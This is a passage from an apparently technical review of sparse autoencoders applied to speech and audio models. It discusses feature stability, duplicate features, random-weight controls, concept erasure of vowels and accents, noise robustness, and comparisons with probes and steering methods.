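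Unfinished training or inactive features may explain much of the disagreement between seeds at layer 1, where an SAE shares only 25% of its features with the version saved halfway through its training. At layer 12, an SAE shares 71% of its features with its halfway version but only 51% with an SAE trained from a different seed, so the seed probably matters there. The sound-effect figures may be too low because that test used only a tenth as many frames as the speech test, and more features may never have activated. Dividing by the number of active features would remove this problem.

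Two SAEs can also learn different features while keeping the same information. Suppose one SAE has a feature for voices between 100 and 200 hertz, and the other has one for voices between 150 and 250 hertz. If pitches are spread evenly, the two features overlap on a third of their combined range, so their IoU is 0.33 and they don't match. Both SAEs may still cover the whole range of pitches, with different boundaries between features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a study of language models whose title describes this kind of situation, found that features in GPT-2 and Gemma-2 generally became more stable with depth, much as they do in HuBERT up to layer 10.

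Stability also depends on the SAE's settings. Outside audio, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that after training on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable with k = 64, 56% with k = 128, and almost none with k = 256. For the two smaller values of k, stability rose with more training. A stability figure for HuBERT with k = 50 is therefore weak evidence about the stability of an audio SAE with hundreds of active features.

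The same study used six statistics from a single training run to predict which features would be stable. These predictions had an AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for predictions based only on how often each feature was active. If this method also works for audio, researchers could flag features that are likely to be unstable without training every SAE several times.

### Duplicates and matches between models

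Aparin and colleagues used the same measure to look for duplicates, which are features that match another feature in the same SAE:

| SAE | Test audio | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | Speech | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| Whisper | Speech | 12.9% | 12.3% | 12.8% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Whisper | Music | 22.3% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

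The paper describes duplicates as rare, at below 5% in the final layers, but on music more than a fifth of the features in the early layers of Whisper-small have a duplicate. These layers are close to those where the team found the most music features, so some of those features may be the same pattern counted twice. For comparison, the team found duplicates for 17% to 48% of features in Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for the language model Gemma 2.

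A duplicate in this sense isn't always redundant. IoU ignores the features' values and directions, so two features could be active on the same frames while one follows loudness and the other follows pitch. Comparing decoder directions as well would distinguish such pairs from true copies.

Layers near the output share more features with each other than early layers do. In HuBERT, 1.5% of layer-1 features have a match in layer 4, and 24% of layer-10 features have one in layer 12. The corresponding figures for Whisper are 15% and 44%. Some of the increase is because layers 10 and 12 are closer together than layers 1 and 4.

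HuBERT and Whisper share almost no features. The overlap on speech peaks at 2.9%, at layer 12, and is only 0.1% at that layer on music. Aparin and colleagues attribute this to the models' different training. But the measure compares frames exactly, so a small difference in timing could also hide a match. If two corresponding features are each active for five frames but one starts two frames later, they share three frames out of seven, for an IoU of 0.43. Allowing a shift of a few frames would show how much of the difference comes from timing. The current results don't justify assuming that a feature found in one speech encoder exists in another.

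### Controls with random weights

Stability tests are valuable partly because an SAE can pass many other tests without having learned much. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* included a control SAE trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features collapsed, but automatic labels for the features could still get high scores.

The equivalent control for audio would be an SAE trained on the activations of a HuBERT model with random weights. Even an untrained network's activations depend on the sound, so some of the SAE's features would probably respond to loud or high-pitched audio. If as many features had convincing labels with the untrained model as with the trained one, the labels would describe the recordings more than anything HuBERT had learned.

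Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs find known features. They created artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 directions active at a time. Each SAE also had 3,200 features, with a target of 20 active at a time. They counted a direction as found if its cosine similarity with some SAE feature was above 0.8.

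When all 3,200 directions were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. BatchTopK found only three, although it explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much more common than others, as expected in real data, TopK found 43%. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a fourth design found only 7% to 9%, and almost all of those were among the most common.

This is a concern for audio because both *AudioSAE* and the CosyVoice3 study use BatchTopK. Aparin and colleagues preferred it for its reconstruction and sparsity, which were poor guides in the artificial test. Rare sounds would be the most likely to be missed. But the test had 32 true directions per dimension, and nobody knows how many concepts a layer of HuBERT represents. The gap between TopK and BatchTopK might be smaller in an easier case. Training both on the same HuBERT activations with two seeds each would test this with little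 compute.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B with parts of the SAE held at or near their random starting values. These restricted SAEs scored close to ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72).

One of the restricted SAEs can still learn a good deal. Its decoder directions could each move as long as their cosine similarity with their starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. A direction within that limit can have a component of 0.6 along a concept, while a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has about 0.02. Fixing the decoder or encoder completely is a stricter control.

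Two SAEs with different random directions should have few features in common, so the 51% to 70% overlap between seeds in HuBERT's late layers suggests that training found structure in the activations. The 7% overlap at layer 1 does not support that conclusion.

Random controls would also strengthen automatic benchmarks. *Functionnally-grounded evaluation of dimensional interpretability in sparse speaker representations* (Saget, Dugué and colleagues, 2026) presents one that combines several measures of how interpretable each dimension of a speaker representation is. Running this benchmark on restricted SAEs would show which measures depend on what the SAE has learned.

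### Erasing a vowel

If a feature is specific, removing it should remove one concept and leave the others intact. Aparin and colleagues tested this with recordings of five people saying the letters of the alphabet. For each vowel letter, they ranked the SAE features from layer 12 of HuBERT by Fisher score, which is high when a feature's average differs between two groups by a large amount relative to its spread within each group. They removed features in that order and after each removal trained a new classifier on the remaining features.

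Removing 1,152 features, or 19% of the dictionary, almost entirely erased the vowel "A". The classifiers still recognised the other vowels until more than 27% of the features, or about 1,660, were gone. Up to that point, their Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing, stayed above 0.75.

The abstract summarizes this as erasing a concept with "only 19-27% of features", but in the experiment, the other vowels begin to disappear at 27%.

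The number of features that must be removed to erase a vowel also depends heavily on the classifier. The main result uses logistic regression without regularisation, which lets the classifier use any trace of the vowel. With standard L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, removing 160 to 400 features was enough, fewer than with HuBERT's original coordinates. Aparin and colleagues prefer the version without regularisation because it is a stricter test, but report that it was numerically unstable because they had more features than training recordings. Erasing a vowel could therefore require removing a few hundred features or more than a thousand.

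In the opposite test, the team started with no features and added the best ones. One or two features were enough to recognise a single vowel with high accuracy, but so were one or two of HuBERT's original coordinates. This test therefore shows no advantage for the SAE. Isolated letters from five speakers may also be too easy a test, since a vowel in running speech changes with the sounds around it.

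### Erasing an accent

For accents, the team used 1,500 recordings each of American, British, Indian, Irish and Scottish English. They masked features, decoded the rest and trained classifiers on the reconstructions. Two-class tasks, such as telling clean from noisy speech, needed about 10 to 150 features for nearly full accuracy, while accent and emotion needed 500 to 3,000. Erasing accent completely took about 2,000 features, a third of the dictionary.

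Some of these 2,000 features may identify speakers instead of accents. The recordings come from VCTK, a dataset of 110 people, so each accent is represented by a limited number of speakers. If the same people appear in the training and test recordings, a classifier can get the accent right by recognising the speaker. The team would then have to remove almost every cue to a speaker's identity before accuracy fell. Testing on speakers who are not in the training recordings would avoid this problem.

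### Why erasing takes so many features

Aparin and colleagues note that removing only tens of SAE features can erase abstract properties, such as a person's gender or occupation, from language models. They say speech requires removing more features because several features carry the same cue, and because a property such as accent is spread across vowels, rhythm and intonation.

A simple calculation shows how demanding the test becomes when information is distributed. Suppose that n independent features each differ between two accents by δ standard deviations. If the features follow a normal distribution and both accents are equally common, the best classifier has an accuracy of

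$$\Phi\left(\frac{\delta \sqrt{n}}{2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With δ = 0.2, one feature gives an accuracy of 54%, which is hardly better than guessing, but 400 of them give 98%. After the removal of 390, the last ten still give 62%. None of these features deserves the label "accent", yet nearly all of them have to go.

*Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) offers some support for the idea that audio information is distributed, although it doesn't use SAEs. It searched language models that accept both sound and text for circuits, which are small sets of components that can do a task when the activations of all other components are replaced with those from a different input. Audio circuits generally preserved less of the model's original behaviour than text circuits with the same share of components.

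A third possible reason is that the SAE itself breaks concepts up. Researchers who study language models describe two ways in which this happens:

- *Splitting* divides a concept among several narrower features. An SAE might have features for giggling, chuckling and loud laughter, but none for laughter in general.
- *Absorption* leaves gaps in a general feature. Suppose that an SAE has one feature for laughter and another for children's voices, and needs both to represent a child laughing. A combined feature for children's laughter would do it with one. Sparsity rewards this, so the laughter feature may stay silent whenever a child laughs.

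Absorption is easy to miss because the strongest examples of the laughter feature would all be laughter, so its label would seem right. Removing the feature would erase most laughter but leave children's laughter, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model represents laughter in a distributed way.

The explanations predict different patterns, which researchers could look for in recordings of "A":

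| Explanation | Features that carry information about "A" |
|---|---|
| Redundancy | Many features are active on the same recordings of "A" |
| Distributed coding | Each feature is active on several letters, slightly more often on "A" |
| Splitting | Each feature is active on only some recordings of "A", and together they cover all of them |
| Absorption | One feature covers most recordings, and a more specific feature is active on those it misses |

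One or two features are enough to identify a vowel well, so splitting is unlikely to be the main reason for the 1,152 features. Redundancy or many weak cues are better explanations. Splitting and absorption remain plausible for broader concepts such as animal sounds, for which the team found no single reliable feature in either encoder.

### What happens to features in poor recordings

Features that work on clean audio may fail when the recording changes. In *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues audited seven frozen audio encoders, which are reused without further training. They trained SAEs and transcoders on the encoders, corrupted the input audio in controlled ways, and steered and removed features.

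Unlike an SAE, which reconstructs its input, a transcoder predicts a different activation. In this study, transcoders predicted the next layer's activations, and the best explained up to 99.8% of the variance. However, no route between layers in Whisper-small was specific to one class of sound. Across all layer transitions, explained variance correlated only weakly (0.123) with how specific the features were to one class, so either one accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other.

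The high score is weak evidence that the transcoder has learned what the layer does, because each transformer layer adds its result to the vector it receives. If the added part is independent of that vector and has 1% of its variance, copying the input already explains about 99% of the variance in the output. Comparing the transcoder with a plain copy, or training it to predict only the added part, would be more informative.

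Batra and colleagues also found that corrupting the audio barely changed the direction of Whisper-small's embeddings, but the sparse features a classifier relied on stopped activating. Whisper-small had the largest drop in classification scores of the seven encoders.

Noise can turn a feature off while barely changing the activation's direction, because a feature makes up only a small part of an activation. Suppose an activation has a length of 10 and a feature scores 1.2, just above the 1.0 it needs to be among the k largest. If noise lowers that score to 0.9, the feature turns off, but the cosine similarity between the two versions of the activation is still above 0.999. Noise can also add strong features of its own, which replace weaker ones because only k features can be on at once.

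The failure could then lie in the SAE rather than in Whisper. A probe trained on Whisper's original activations and tested on the same corrupted audio would help show which. If the probe stayed accurate, the activations would still contain the information and only the sparse code would have lost it. Either way, anyone who wants to use a feature as a detector should test it with noise, echo and different microphones.

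The audit found that in a version of CLAP, the evidence for a label was concentrated in only about eight SAE features on average, while speech encoders spread it over larger and less specific sets. CLAP learns from captions that often name the sounds, so its training favours the kind of categories that the labels use. The training of Whisper and HuBERT does not similarly favour separating sounds such as a dog and a siren.

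### Comparison with linear probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared SAE features with linear probes in language models. According to Aparin and colleagues' summary, the features had no advantage in several classification tasks.

SAE features also did little to improve the hallucination classifiers in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. Accuracy levelled off at just 50 to 100 features for both Whisper-small and large-v3. A short list of features is easier to inspect than 768 weights on unnamed coordinates, but only if the features have reliable labels.

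Probes are also much smaller than SAEs. Martel and colleagues used linear probes with 513 parameters each to recover loudness and reverberation from CLAP, with an R² of at least 0.76 for loudness and 0.67 for reverberation on all five of their datasets. A single SAE in *AudioSAE* has more than nine million parameters.

A failed probe needs as much scrutiny as a failed feature, however. Martel and colleagues' linear probe failed on spectral centroid in hertz but mostly worked on relative pitch, which is the same quantity in semitones. Part of the failure may come from training. On white noise, their settings allow about 31,250 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, so each weight could move by only about 31, while the targets ran into the thousands. Unless the team rescaled the targets, training may have ended before the probe could fit them. R² was above −1 only on the two largest datasets, which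 allow the most steps. Brightness may therefore have a usable direction in CLAP, at least on a logarithmic scale.

### Comparison with other ways to steer

AxBench (Wu et al., 2025) tests methods for making a language model write about a given concept. A second language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction, and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one gives a zero overall. SAEs did worse than simple baselines, and a plain prompt worked best.

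Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that poor labels and settings were partly to blame. They labelled the features of existing SAEs for Gemma 2 using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for features that were active on a large share of the words in posts with that tag, were rarely active elsewhere, and showed signs of affecting the model's output. They kept the 50 best pairs of features and tags and tuned the steering strength for each.

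With this method, SAEs came close to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices, but still did not match prompting. The result applies to selected features, and finding them required labelled data. This weakens one of the main arguments for SAEs, that they need no labels. The speech steering studies also needed labelled or paired recordings to find their features.

AxBench's combined score and prompting baseline would both be useful in audio. A similar score could penalize damage to the speech so heavily that an angry voice with unintelligible words would score zero. CosyVoice3 accepts written instructions, so the natural baseline for steering accent or speaking rate is to request the same change in those instructions.

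Jørgensen and Hansen also correct the F1 score for how common a label is. If π is the label's share of the data and π₀ is a reference share, they use

$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}\,FP + FN}$$

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. A feature that is always active then scores 2π₀/(1 + π₀) for every label. With π₀ = 0.1, that is 0.18, so such a feature could no longer pass Aparin and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 just because a label is common.

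### Phonological directions from labelled contrasts

Speech researchers already have a detailed theory of which properties distinguish one sound from another. For example, "b" and "p" differ in voicing, the vibration of the vocal folds, and so do "d" and "t". Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, tested whether speech encoders represent such properties as directions. If they do, then

$$r_b \approx r_p + (r_d - r_t)$$

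where r is the average activation over one occurrence of a sound. An analogy succeeded if the right-hand side was more similar to "b" than a random other sound was, but less similar than another recording of "b". These are the best success rates:

| Representation | English (236 groups of four sounds) | 95 other languages (468 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM Large | 92% | 93% |
| HuBERT Large | 94% | 45% |
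| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 61% | 39% |
| MFCCs, a standard summary of the spectrum | 19% | 19% |
| Mel-spectrogram | 0% | 0% |

All three encoders were trained only on English, so WavLM's result on other languages is impressive. But the test is fairly lenient, because "p" may already be closer to "b" than a random sound is. A harder version would require the sum to be closer to "b" than either "p" or "d" is alone.

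Choi and colleagues have stronger evidence from synthesis. They computed a voicing direction by subtracting WavLM's average activations for unvoiced consonants from its average activations for voiced ones. They then added different amounts of this direction to the model's activations and turned the result back into sound. The measured acoustics changed steadily in the direction phonetics predicts, and they found the same for height, nasality and four other properties.

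An SAE may have trouble finding directions for properties that several sounds share. Suppose a language has eight consonants that differ in three yes-or-no properties. A dictionary with one feature per consonant needs one active feature for each sound, while a dictionary with one feature per property needs up to three. Sparsity favours the first dictionary, which has no separate feature for what "b" and "d" have in common. The decoder directions could still preserve this relation, in which case the difference between those for "b" and "p" should resemble the difference between those for "d" and "t". Researchers could test this in the existing HuBERT dictionaries.

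For a known property with labelled examples, comparing the model's average activations with and without the property is a better first choice than using a sparse autoencoder. The comparison takes minutes to compute, the labels already name the property, and there is no need to search through thousands of features.

### Searching for unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues (2025) defend SAEs as a way to discover concepts that nobody has thought of, but consider them much less suited to detecting or changing concepts that people can already specify. Jørgensen and Hansen similarly describe an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. A researcher has to think of voicing before computing a voicing direction, whereas training an SAE on unlabelled audio produces thousands of candidate directions.

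Sparse autoencoders have found some good examples of interpretable features in audio models, such as a MusicGen feature for a single held note and HuBERT features for the start and end of speech. As a tool for discovery, a sparse autoencoder doesn't have to be more accurate than a probe, but enough of the candidate features it finds have to turn out to be real for the search to be worth the effort.

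Researchers could take 100 random features from an audio SAE, write down what each seems to represent, and collect new recordings with and without that property. They could train a probe on half of these recordings to learn whether the audio model represents the property at all, and use the other half to measure how well the SAE feature detects it. Repeating the search with a second seed would show how many of the discoveries depend on chance, and repeating it with individual neurons in place of features would show how many needed an SAE.
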